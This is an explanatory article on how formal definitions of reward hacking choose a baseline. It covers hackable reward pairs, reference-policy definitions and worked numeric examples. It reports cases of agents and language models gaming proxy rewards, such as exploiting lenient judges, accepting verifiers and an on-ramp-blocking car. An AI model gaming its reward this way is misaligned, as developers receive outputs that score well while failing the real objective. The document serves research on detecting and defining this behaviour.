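# The choice of baseline in formal definitions of reward hacking

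## What a definition of reward hacking has to compare

Reward hacking occurs when a system trained to maximize a score learns behaviour that scores well but does badly on the result its builders wanted. The score is a measurable stand-in for that result, which the builders cannot measure directly. The term belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, takes actions, receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them.

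Developers now use training of this kind on most large language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains on the second model's scores. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program such as a unit test or a maths checker supplies the score. With either method, an answer can score well without being what the developers want. For example, a confident tone may win approval without improving the answer, and a correct final result may rest on made-up reasoning.

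*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking as optimization that shifts a model towards outputs with the highest stand-in score while "degrading" the true objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which gave the first formal definition, starts from the phrase "poor performance". Both terms imply a comparison but don't specify what the performance is compared with. A formal definition has to specify a baseline, which is compared with a policy's true performance to decide whether optimization has failed. Existing definitions use different baselines.

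### Worse than what?

The usual example of reward hacking is a boat-racing agent described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent learned to play CoastRunners, a game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not directly for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

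Hardly anyone disputes that this is reward hacking. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, opens with the same boat and remarks that "you kind of know it when you see it". It is harder to say what the boat did worse than. If the goal is to finish, it did worse than a human player. It is much less clear that it did worse than a boat that never left the starting line, since that boat doesn't finish either.

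*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) reduces the race to a small ring of cells. The agent gets 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. A performance function that the agent never sees counts net laps, measured as clockwise motion minus counter-clockwise motion over 100 steps. Stepping back and forth on one arrow tile earns as much reward as driving around the ring, but makes no net progress. On the hidden measure, the back-and-forth agent scores far below one that drives laps, the same as one that never moves, and above one that goes round backwards. The paper also warns that, in its environments generally, an agent that does nothing can score lower on the hidden measure than one that reaches its goal unsafely.

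The same thing happens with language models on the ring. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave several models a text version of it, with episodes of 50 steps and no description of the goal or the rewards. GPT-5-mini ended up moving back and forth between two cells and averaged 12.66 on the hidden measure, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps and averaged 48.42. Çağatan and Zhao call the back-and-forth movement an exploit, and it looks like one compared with driving laps. But GPT-4.1-mini averaged −14.00, and GPT-5-mini did well compared with that. The visible reward also complicates the label, because GPT-5-mini collected less of it than the model that drove laps (9.43 against 24.07).

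### Policies, rewards and returns

The formal definitions all use policies in a Markov decision process, which has states $s$, actions $a$, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a discount factor $\gamma$ ($0 \le \gamma < 1$) that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. A language model is a policy, for example with the prompt as the state and the whole answer as the action.

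A reward function assigns a number to every pair of state and action. The true reward, $R$, scores outcomes the way the designer wants, but usually nobody can measure it directly. The proxy reward, $\tilde{R}$, is the function that training optimizes.

The return of a policy is the total discounted reward it earns on average. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a normalized version, which comes to

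$$J(\pi, R) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(s_t, a_t)].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights on the steps add up to 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first step has weight 0.1, the second 0.09, the third 0.081, and so on. Every policy has a true return $J(\pi, R)$ and a proxy return $J(\pi, \tilde{R})$.

There is another route to the same number. Instead of following the policy through time, count how often it visits each state-action pair, with less weight on later visits:

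$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).$$

This is the policy's occupancy measure. The expected reward at step $t$ is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of being at that pair times its reward. Put that into the formula for the return, swap the order of the two sums, and the sum over time turns into $\mu_\pi$:

$$J(\pi, R) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a).$$

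If the occupancies and the rewards are each written as a list of numbers, the return is their inner product, which is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. Skalse and colleagues use the same identity, as does *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Both leave out the factor $1-\gamma$, which scales every return equally and so never changes which of two policies has the higher return.

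The identity separates behaviour from evaluation. The occupancy measure depends only on the policy and its environment, so one can hold the behaviour fixed, replace the proxy reward with the true one, and see how the evaluation changes.

Return is also linear in occupancy. If an agent tosses a fair coin at the start to choose which of two policies to follow throughout, its occupancy measure is the average of the two policies' occupancy measures, and its return is the average of their returns under any reward function. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes this geometrically. The occupancy measures of all policies form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Its corners belong to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, so at least one deterministic policy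 is always proxy-optimal, meaning that it has the highest possible proxy return.

### Two demands on a definition

In this notation, reward hacking informally means that increasing $J(\pi, \tilde{R})$ leads to a low $J(\pi, R)$. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argue that a definition needs two more things.

A definition of reward hacking must exclude functions that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward with its sign flipped, $\tilde{R} = -R$. Optimizing this function minimizes the true return, which fits the informal idea of reward hacking, but nobody would have chosen it as a proxy for $R$. This argument rests on how people use the term, not on a theorem, but it seems right. Training on a flipped sign is a programming bug, whereas the CoastRunners researchers reasonably but wrongly assumed that scoring points would go along with racing well.

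Defining a reasonable proxy is harder. Some work on robust decision-making requires the proxy to stay within a fixed distance of the true reward for every state and action, $|R(s,a) - \tilde{R}(s,a)| \le c$. Laidlaw and colleagues reject this requirement because in many realistic cases of reward hacking the two differ by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states. A proxy can work well for all the behaviour its designer had in mind and still be very wrong in situations the designer never considered.

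The definition must also set a threshold for "bad". An RLHF run that ends in nonsensical text is clearly bad, but Laidlaw and colleagues ask about one that ends in mediocre outputs that aren't obviously bad. They don't think that missing the optimum should be enough. In his talk, Laidlaw explains that someone who optimizes a proxy is unlikely to land exactly on the best policy for the true reward, and that a policy reasonably close to it is probably fine. The threshold therefore has to be somewhere below policies that are reasonably close to the best one.

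Their own definition uses a reference policy to meet both demands. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also interprets the definition as restricting which proxies count and setting a threshold on the outcome. In principle, one can judge whether a proxy was reasonable before any training, by comparing two reward functions, but judging whether the outcome is bad requires looking at the policy that training produces. A definition could therefore use unrelated standards for the proxy and the outcome, or not test the proxy at all.

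### An example with four answers

An example with invented numbers makes the threshold question easier to handle. Suppose a language model receives a single prompt and can give one of four answers, A to D. Suppose also that we know each answer's true reward, which no real developer does.

| | A | B | C | D | True return | Proxy return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 0 | 4 | 10 | 6 | | |
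| Proxy reward | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | | |
| Weak model W (probabilities) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.4 | 1.85 |
| Strong model S (probabilities) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Proxy-optimal policy (probabilities) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

The proxy is plausible. Like the true reward, it ranks the useless answer A lowest and B next. It is wrong only at the top, where it ranks D above C. For example, C might be a plain, correct answer and D a longer one with an error that the reward model misses.

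This example has only one step, so the occupancy measure is just the list of answer probabilities, and each return is the sum of the rewards weighted by those probabilities. For W the true return is 0.50 × 0 + 0.40 × 4 + 0.05 × 10 + 0.05 × 6 = 2.4. The simplification isn't far from practice in RLHF, which Laidlaw and colleagues describe as essentially a contextual bandit, a problem in which the agent is given a situation and acts once before the episode ends. The simplification fails for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because their early actions change which states they meet later.

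Suppose a developer now optimizes the proxy fully, with nothing keeping the model near its starting point. D has the highest proxy reward, so the trained model always answers D, whether training began from W or from S. Its true return is 6. An auditor who saw only the final model could not tell which run produced it, although one run started at a true return of 2.4 and the other at 8.7. An answer with a true return of 10 was available in both runs.

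Is that reward hacking? It depends on what the 6 has to beat. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, survey the reference values in earlier work and add two of their own. Together with a few from other papers, the candidates are these:

- Every other policy can serve as the comparison, as in Skalse and colleagues' definition, which asks whether the proxy and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite order.
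- A reference policy is one chosen policy, such as the model before fine-tuning, whose true return the optimized policy must not fall below.
- Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, compare a policy with its own predecessor, one training update earlier, and count the update as reward hacking if proxy return went up and true return went down.
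- The best possible policy is the standard behind regret, the gap between the highest achievable true return and the return of the policy under judgment.
- Normalized regret brings in the worst possible policy as well, by dividing that gap by the distance between best and worst.
- A distribution over policies would weight each misranking by how likely training is to run into the policies involved, an idea that Skalse and colleagues leave to future work.
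- The no-agent value, which Marklund and colleagues call "baseline value", is the true return if the designer never deploys the agent at all.
- An agent that picks its actions uniformly at random is a common zero point for reporting scores in reinforcement learning.
- A highly competent agent with a goal unrelated to human preferences was an earlier idea of Marklund and colleagues, who dropped it because its value depends on facts about the environment that are hard to establish.
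- The orthogonal value, which they adopted instead, is the true return of a very simply described course of events that carries no information about what the designer wants, for instance one in which every state is a uniform random draw.

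## Comparing every policy with every other

Skalse and colleagues wanted to know when it is safe to optimize a proxy. They began with an easier question: when could optimizing a proxy make behaviour worse? They had a practical reason for putting it so broadly. Reinforcement learning often settles on a policy well short of the best one, its results vary a lot from run to run, and sometimes the true return suddenly collapses while the proxy return keeps climbing. So they assume nothing about the route training takes, except that it tends towards policies with a higher proxy return, and they compare every pair of policies. (The version in the NeurIPS conference proceedings has a slightly different title, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022).)

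Fix an environment and a set of policies $\Pi$. The proxy $\tilde{R}$ and the true reward $R$ are a hackable pair on $\Pi$ if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J(\pi', \tilde{R}) > J(\pi, \tilde{R}) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi', R) < J(\pi, R).$$

If no two policies in $\Pi$ satisfy this, the pair is unhackable. The pair can still be unhackable if the proxy gives two policies the same return when their true returns differ, or different returns when their true returns are equal.

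In the four-answer example, always answering C has a true return of 10 and a proxy return of 5, while always answering D has a true return of 6 and a proxy return of 8. Switching from C to D raises the proxy return but lowers the true return, which is enough to make the pair of reward functions hackable. This holds whether training starts from the weak model W or the strong model S, because the definition doesn't include the starting model.

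Some pairs are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent on $\Pi$ if they rank its policies in the same order, and a reward function trivial on $\Pi$ if it gives every policy there the same return. A constant reward is trivial, so it is unhackable with respect to any reward function, including both $R$ and $-R$, but training on it teaches the model nothing.

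The interesting cases would lie in between, where a proxy leaves out some of what the designer cares about but never reverses the designer's ranking of any two policies. Skalse and colleagues call one kind of such proxy a simplification. A simplification of $R$ ties at least one pair of policies that $R$ ranks differently, keeps all of $R$'s ties, and never reverses the order of a pair.

### A robot with three rooms

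Their first example is a robot that cleans some subset of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a reward, and the robot's return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans.

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Result | Reversed pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Unhackable | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Hackable | Attic alone against bedroom and kitchen |
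| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Unhackable | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Hackable | Attic and bedroom against kitchen alone |

Leaving the kitchen out of the proxy is harmless when all rooms are worth 1. Any increase in the proxy return is at least 1, and a change in the kitchen can subtract at most 1, so the true return can't fall. If the proxy includes only the attic, a gain of 1 there can come with a loss of 2 elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to ignoring differences in value between rooms. Counting rooms is good enough if the kitchen is worth 2, since any two rooms are then worth at least as much as any one room, but not if it is worth 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than two other rooms. Roughly, a proxy can omit details if together they matter no more than any single detail it keeps.

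Only one of the two safe proxies is a simplification of its true reward. Counting rooms simplifies (1, 1.5, 2) because its only change is to give equal returns to some policies that the true reward ranks differently. The proxy (1, 1, 0) is not a simplification of (1, 1, 1), because it gives different returns to cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen, which have equal true returns.

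All of this assumes that the robot follows a deterministic policy, which here means a fixed list of rooms. If the robot can also decide by tossing a coin, the proxy (1, 1, 0) fails too. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic only on heads, has a true return of 1.5 and a proxy return of 0.5. A robot that cleans only the attic has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 1, which is better by the proxy and worse by the true reward.

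### Why mixtures matter

Randomizing causes the same problem in the four-answer example. Without D, which the proxy overrates, answers A, B and C have true rewards 0, 4 and 10 and proxy rewards 0, 3 and 5, so both rewards rank them the same way. If the model must always give the same answer, it has three policies, and the two rewards don't rank any pair of them in opposite order.

But a model that answers A half the time and C half the time has a true return of 5 and a proxy return of 2.5, while one that always answers B has a true return of 4 and a proxy return of 3. Moving from the mixture to B therefore raises the proxy return by 0.5 and lowers the true return by 1. This reversal occurs because B lies 40 percent of the way from A to C in true reward but 60 percent of the way in proxy reward, and the even mixture lies between the two, at 50 percent. The proxy would have to give B exactly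 2 to remove every such reversal.

Skalse and colleagues prove that something like this always happens if policies can depend on the past. The policies so far have been stationary, meaning that their action probabilities depend only on the current state. A non-stationary policy can also use the history, so it can choose between two policies by an initial coin toss and then follow the chosen one. Suppose that $R$ and $\tilde{R}$ are unhackable on the set of all such policies and that neither is trivial.

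1. Some policy $\pi^*$ has the highest possible return under both rewards. If none did, the best policy for $R$ would have a lower proxy return than the best policy for $\tilde{R}$ and a higher true return, which is a reversed pair. By the same reasoning, some policy $\pi_\perp$ has the lowest return under both.
2. Let $\pi_\lambda$ follow $\pi^*$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi_\perp$ otherwise. Under either reward, its return is $\lambda J(\pi^*) + (1-\lambda) J(\pi_\perp)$. Since neither reward is trivial, both returns rise steadily as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1.
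3. Now take any policy $\pi$. Exactly one mixture, with $\lambda = \alpha$, matches its true return, and exactly one, with $\lambda = \beta$, matches its proxy return.
4. Suppose $\alpha < \beta$. Then the mixture halfway between, with $\lambda = (\alpha+\beta)/2$, has a higher true return than $\pi$ and a lower proxy return. That is a reversed pair, so $\alpha < \beta$ is impossible. So is $\alpha > \beta$, for the mirror-image reason.
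5. Hence $\alpha = \beta$ for every policy. Each one lies the same fraction of the way from worst to best under both rewards, so the two rewards order all policies identically and are equivalent.

For B in the three-answer example, $\alpha$ is 0.4, $\beta$ is 0.6, and the halfway mixture is the even mix of A and C.

The argument doesn't transfer directly to stationary policies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a hallway in which an agent can go left or right. If the agent tosses a coin once to choose between "always left" and "always right", it keeps going in one direction. If it mixes the action probabilities instead, it tosses a coin at every step and wanders back and forth. The argument is easy to repair for the set of all stationary policies. Their occupancy measures form a convex polytope, so some stationary policy has exactly the same occupancy measure as the one-toss mixture,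 and therefore the same returns. The repair is harder for a smaller set of policies, because it may contain neither the best policy nor the worst.

### Theorem 1 and its reach

Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers smaller sets of stationary policies, provided they contain an open set. An open set is a region of policies where one can change the action probabilities slightly, in any direction, without leaving the region. In every finite environment, two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on a set that meets this condition must be equivalent on it.

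The proof starts with a policy in the open region and treats its occupancy measure as a point in space. Return is linear in the occupancy measure, so the points with the same true return as this one form a flat sheet through it, as do the points with the same proxy return. If the two sheets differ, they cross, and a wedge between them contains points with higher proxy return and lower true return. Because the region is open, the policy can move a little in every direction, so some nearby policy lies in that wedge. An unhackable pair must therefore have the same sheets, with higher returns on the same side. By linearity, this holds for all policies.

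A proxy that is equivalent to the true reward can differ from it only in limited ways. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates an earlier result that two reward functions order all policies the same way exactly when three operations can turn one into the other. The first is multiplying by a positive constant. The second, called $S'$-redistribution, moves reward between possible next states while keeping the average for each state and action. The third is potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for some function $\Phi$ of the state. Over a whole run these additions cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting state, which no policy can influence. So a proxy that is unhackable over all policies either is the true reward changed only by these operations or gives every policy the same value. Laidlaw and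 colleagues call this requirement "clearly too restrictive".

Skalse and colleagues check two ways of excluding policies that no sensible training run would produce, and neither rules out the reversals. The first keeps only policies whose return is within some fixed margin of the best. The second keeps only nearly deterministic policies, which take one action in each state with at least some fixed probability below 1. Both restricted sets of policies contain open sets, however narrow the margin, so Theorem 1 applies to both.

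The same applies to policies close to a given base policy, which matters for language models because RLHF usually penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point. Suppose a policy's answer probabilities can differ from W's by at most one percentage point. Moving one point from C to D raises the proxy return from 1.85 to 1.88 and lowers the true return from 2.40 to 2.36. Removing D doesn't help, because moving half a point each from A and C to B raises the proxy return by 0.005 and lowers the true return by 0.01. A tighter limit makes these losses smaller but never removes them. Staying near the starting model may well limit the damage, but it does not make a proxy safe under this definition, which doesn't take the size of the loss into account.

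Skalse and colleagues point out that if the proxy is a reward function for one narrow task, such as cleaning, and the true reward reflects people's broader values, the two are almost bound to be a hackable pair. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting and validating that policy before deployment, which seems sensible. But their claim that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized" goes further than the theorem, which shows only that a reversed pair of policies exists. A given training run may not move from one to the other.

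### Finite sets, and a correction

When the set of policies is finite, unhackable proxies that are neither equivalent nor trivial can exist again. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, which is why the cleaning robot had safe proxies before randomized policies were allowed. Theorem 2, as Skalse and colleagues published it, covers any finite set with at least two policies whose occupancy measures differ. It states that for every reward function $R$, there is a non-trivial $\tilde{R}$ that is unhackable with $R$ but not equivalent to it.

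The proof gradually changes $R$ into $-R$, which reverses the order of every pair of policies with different returns. Two policies must tie before their order can reverse. At the first point where two policies with different returns under $R$ become tied, the reward function has therefore not yet reversed any pair. For example, if the only policies are "always A", "always B" and "always C", lowering B's reward from 4 to A's reward of 0 gives (0, 0, 10), which ties A with B and keeps C on top. When all the true returns differ, as they do here, the construction gives a simplification.

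Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, found a missing condition, which is that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. If they do, the path from $R$ to $-R$ can't avoid trivial reward functions, as it has to. Along a line, a linear function rises throughout, falls throughout or stays flat, so any second reward function ranks the policies in the same order as $R$, ranks them in the reverse order, or ties them all.

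The published theorem fails in the smallest case it covers, which is two policies. If the only policies are "always A" and "always C", two reward functions that each prefer one policy to the other must either agree or rank the policies in reverse. The corrected version requires that the policies' visit counts, which are occupancy measures without the factor $1-\gamma$, do not all lie on one line. Two points always lie on a line, so two policies never meet this condition. Adding the even mix of A and C doesn't help, because it lies on the same line, but adding "always B" makes the theorem true.

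Bhamidipaty and colleagues say that the correction is minor and that the extra condition is easy to satisfy in practice. They are right about any varied set of policies, but not about a set of only two. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, for example, applies the definition to just the optimized policy and the reference policy.

Even on finite sets of policies, the choice of safe proxies can be narrow. Skalse and colleagues work through an environment with two states and two actions, where the action determines the next state. Its four deterministic policies can be ordered in 24 ways, but reward functions can produce only 12 of those orders. A reward function can give two of the policies equal value while giving the others different values. If it gives three policies equal value, the fourth must have that value too, because the policies' occupancy measures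 lie in a plane, and a linear function that is equal at three corners of a triangle is constant across the plane.

A finite set of policies may also leave out the ones that training produces. Training adjusts a language model's probabilities in small steps, and the model is a stochastic policy at every step, so a guarantee that covers only deterministic policies has little relevance to such a run.

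### From wrong rewards to wrong predictions

Bhamidipaty and colleagues found the missing condition while extending the definition to world models, which are learned simulators that predict what the environment will do next. Here the reward function is correct and the predictions are wrong. A world model is exploitable if one policy has a higher return than another in the model but a lower return in the real environment. The proof of Theorem 1 doesn't carry over, because changing the dynamics changes the occupancy measures, so the two returns are no longer linear functions on one shared polytope. Instead, they look at which small policy changes improve each return. If some change improves the return in the model and worsens it in reality, a small enough step in that direction gives a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere in an open region, the two returns must order all policies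 identically. So on any set containing an open set, a world model is exploitable unless it ranks every policy correctly or one of the two returns is the same for every policy. The proof covers hackable rewards as a special case. Theorem 2, however, has no counterpart, because they construct three policies, not on a line, whose order is the same under all possible dynamics, so no model of them can be neither equivalent nor exploitable.

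Engineers run into related problems. *GroundedDream* (2026) compared successive versions of a robot policy inside several world models and in a simulator. Two of the world models overestimated success, most of all for the weaker versions, and so made the policies look more alike than they were. This blurs the ranking but doesn't necessarily reverse it. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) describes a clearer case of exploitation, in which an agent trained inside a learned model of a ten-hero battle game was learning to stop fighting. Its win rate in real games fell, but no measurement inside the model tracked the decline.

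### Objections to the definition

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and raise the main objections themselves. They are most concerned that it is symmetric, meaning that a hackable pair stays hackable when the proxy and the true reward are swapped. A proxy can therefore count as hackable because of a policy with a low proxy return and a very high true return, even though training on the proxy is unlikely to find that policy. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

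Some such policies are harmful, though. If the behaviour is simple, training may reach it early. The good results then lead developers to trust the proxy, and further optimization makes things worse. Considering only sequences of policies along which the proxy return rises would not break the symmetry, because any hackable pair, taken in the right order, is already such a sequence. The weighting by probability mentioned earlier looks more promising.

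The definition also ignores how much true return is lost. With answers A, B and C only, a step that raises the proxy return never lowers the true return by as much as 2. The worst steps start near a mix of 40 percent A and 60 percent C, which has a true return of 6, and end at B, which has 4. With D available, the loss can be arbitrarily close to 6.25. Always answering C gives a proxy return of 5 and a true return of 10, while answering D five times in eight and A the other three gives the same proxy return but a true return of 3.75. The definition labels the proxy hackable in both cases, as it does when the proxy is the true reward with its sign flipped. It therefore meets neither of Laidlaw and colleagues' two demands.

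One remedy that Skalse and colleagues propose is to count a reversal only if the true returns differ by more than some tolerance $\varepsilon$. With a tolerance of 2, the three-answer proxy passes and the four-answer proxy doesn't. Bhamidipaty and colleagues work out a similar version for world models, in which the two policies must differ by more than $\varepsilon$ both in the model and in reality. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let returns be plain discounted sums, and let $\delta$ be the model's largest error about the next state, measured as the total variation distance between the predicted and the real probabilities. Then no reversal of that size is possible as long as the effective planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most

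$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this gives 11 steps. Cutting the error to a quarter raises that to only 21 steps. Still, the guarantee applies to a model known to be imperfect, and it holds on every set of policies. No such guarantee is possible under the strict definition.

Finally, a hackable pair need not lead to hacking. In the four-answer example, a training run that starts from W and ends at "always D" raises the true return from 2.4 to 6, although the true return may fall slightly along the way. Suppose that after training for time $t$, each answer's probability is proportional to its probability under W multiplied by $e^{t\tilde{R}}$. The true return then rises to about 6.07 before falling towards 6 as D replaces C.

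Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give the exact condition for a run to contain such a reversal when the reward comes from a verifier that accepts or rejects each answer. They assume that it accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of answers it accepts and $q$ the share of those that are wrong, so that the proxy return is $p$ and the true return is $p(1-q)$. They model training as smooth gradient ascent on $p$. The run then contains an earlier and a later policy in opposite order if and only if, at some moment,

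$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p},$$

where the dots mark rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards wrong ones, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more answers overall. For example, if acceptance rises from 60 to 65 percent while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 10 to 20 percent, the share of correct answers falls from 54 to 52 percent. A developer can't check this from the training record alone, because Moya and colleagues prove that the record looks the same whether or not some accepted answers are wrong.

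Experiments also show hackable setups that models don't exploit. In one set of text games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), two of the five models tested never used the available hack, and the other three often needed several games to discover it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model using other language models as judges, several of which accepted meaningless answers as correct. The trained model came to exploit its judge in 12 of 36 runs, and only on hard problems. It first exploited the flaw with the highest product of two rates measured before training: how often the starting model produced that kind of answer, and how often the judge accepted it.

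## Comparing with a reference policy

A training run that raises the weak model W's true return from 2.4 to 6 has improved the model, however many pairs of policies the proxy misranks. A definition can reflect this only if it includes a fixed point of comparison. Laidlaw and colleagues choose a single policy and measure the trained policy against it. They call the policy used for comparison the "reference policy" in the abstract of the version published at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, and the "base policy" in other versions.

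Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy. A reward function $\tilde{R}$ is an r-correlated proxy for the true reward $R$ if the two have a positive correlation over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}\left[\frac{\tilde{R}(s,a) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \tilde{R})}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}} \cdot \frac{R(s,a) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0.$$

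The average is over the reference policy's occupancy measure, and $\sigma_{\tilde{R}}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards over the same pairs. Each fraction is the number of standard deviations by which a reward lies above or below its average. The product of the two fractions is positive when both rewards for a pair are above their averages or both are below. The true reward with its sign flipped has a correlation of −1, so it doesn't count as a proxy.

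An r-correlated proxy is hackable relative to the reference if optimizing it fully can end below the reference policy's true return:

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R) \quad \text{for some} \quad \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \tilde{R}).$$

If several policies tie for the highest proxy return, the word "some" means that only one of them has to do worse than the reference policy to meet the definition. Laidlaw and colleagues also use "reward hacking" for any policy trained on such a proxy that does worse than the reference, even if training stopped short of the optimum.

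State-action pairs that the reference policy never visits have no effect on the correlation. If W never gave answer D, the true reward of D could be 6 or −600 and the proxy would still qualify. Laidlaw and colleagues count this as an advantage over requiring the two rewards to stay close everywhere. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) treat every reward function with a given correlation to the proxy as a possible true reward and train a policy to do well under the worst of them. The drawback is that the worst case has no lower limit on pairs the reference never visits. When they score policies by the worst case, they therefore leave out trajectories that contain such pairs and report separately how often each policy visits such pairs.

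### Average speed and the blocked on-ramp

One of Laidlaw and colleagues' test cases is a simulated highway with an on-ramp, where most cars behave like human drivers and a few autonomous cars are meant to help traffic flow. The true reward favours short commutes, while the proxy favours a high average speed. According to Liu and colleagues, the two rewards are otherwise the same, with identical terms for acceleration and the gaps between cars.

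The reference policy makes the autonomous cars drive roughly as a person would. Laidlaw and colleagues generated driving data with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving, and trained a policy to imitate it. When the cars drive like this, high speeds coincide with short commutes, because both depend on whether the road is clear. Average speed therefore qualifies as a proxy.

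When trained on average speed alone, an autonomous car learned to stop on the ramp and stay there, blocking the cars behind it. Nobody merges, so the cars on the highway have no reason to slow down. This can raise the average speed. Suppose that ten cars could all merge and travel at 20 metres per second. If two of them are stuck on the ramp and the other eight travel at 30, the average rises to 24, but the commutes of the two stuck cars grow without limit. In the experiments, the reference policy had a true return of about −2,280, and the policy trained on the proxy had a median of about −57,380 over five runs.

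The correlation did not reveal this problem because human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp permanently, so a blocked ramp has almost no weight in the reference policy's occupancy measure. The outcome clearly counts as reward hacking under the definition, and most people would also call it that.

### Two verdicts on the same answer

In the four-answer example, either model, W or S, can serve as the reference. Under W, the average product of the two rewards is 9.7 and the product of their averages is 2.4 × 1.85 = 4.44, so their covariance is 5.26. The standard deviations are 2.73 for the true reward and 2.15 for the proxy, so the correlation is 5.26 / (2.73 × 2.15), or about 0.90. Under S, the covariance is 2.71 and the standard deviations are 2.78 and 1.42, so the correlation is about 0.69.

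| Reference policy | Correlation | True return of the reference | True return of "always D" | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak model W | 0.90 | 2.4 | 6 | Not hackable |
| Strong model S | 0.69 | 8.7 | 6 | Hackable |

The correlation is lower under S because S seldom gives A or B, the answers that the proxy ranks correctly, so the mistake about C and D carries more weight. It is still clearly positive, so the proxy qualifies under both models, and the verdicts differ only because the threshold differs.

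This definition avoids the symmetry that was Skalse and colleagues' main worry about their own. If we swap the two rewards, so that the model is trained to maximize the true reward and evaluated on the proxy, the trained model always answers C, which has a proxy return of 5. That is above the proxy return of either starting model, so the true reward is not hackable relative to W or S. Only proxy-optimal policies count under this definition, so a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return can't make a proxy hackable.

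The correlation condition also has a direct meaning for training. Use the same simple model of a run as before, in which each answer's probability after time $t$ is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{t\tilde{R}}$. At the start, an answer's probability $p$ then grows at the rate $p\,(\tilde{R} - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \tilde{R}))$. Multiply by the true reward and add up over the answers, and the result is the covariance of the two rewards:

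$$\frac{d}{dt} J(\pi_t, R)\Big|_{t=0} = \operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(R, \tilde{R}).$$

In a problem with a single prompt, a positive correlation means that the first steps of training away from the reference raise the true return. When training starts from S, the true return rises from 8.7 to about 9.06. It falls back to 8.7 by the time the proxy return has risen from 4.7 to about 5.8, and then keeps falling towards 6. A developer who stopped early enough would have improved on S by training on a hackable proxy.

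### One policy for two jobs

This definition uses the reference policy to determine which reward functions count as proxies and to set the true return below which the outcome counts as hacking.

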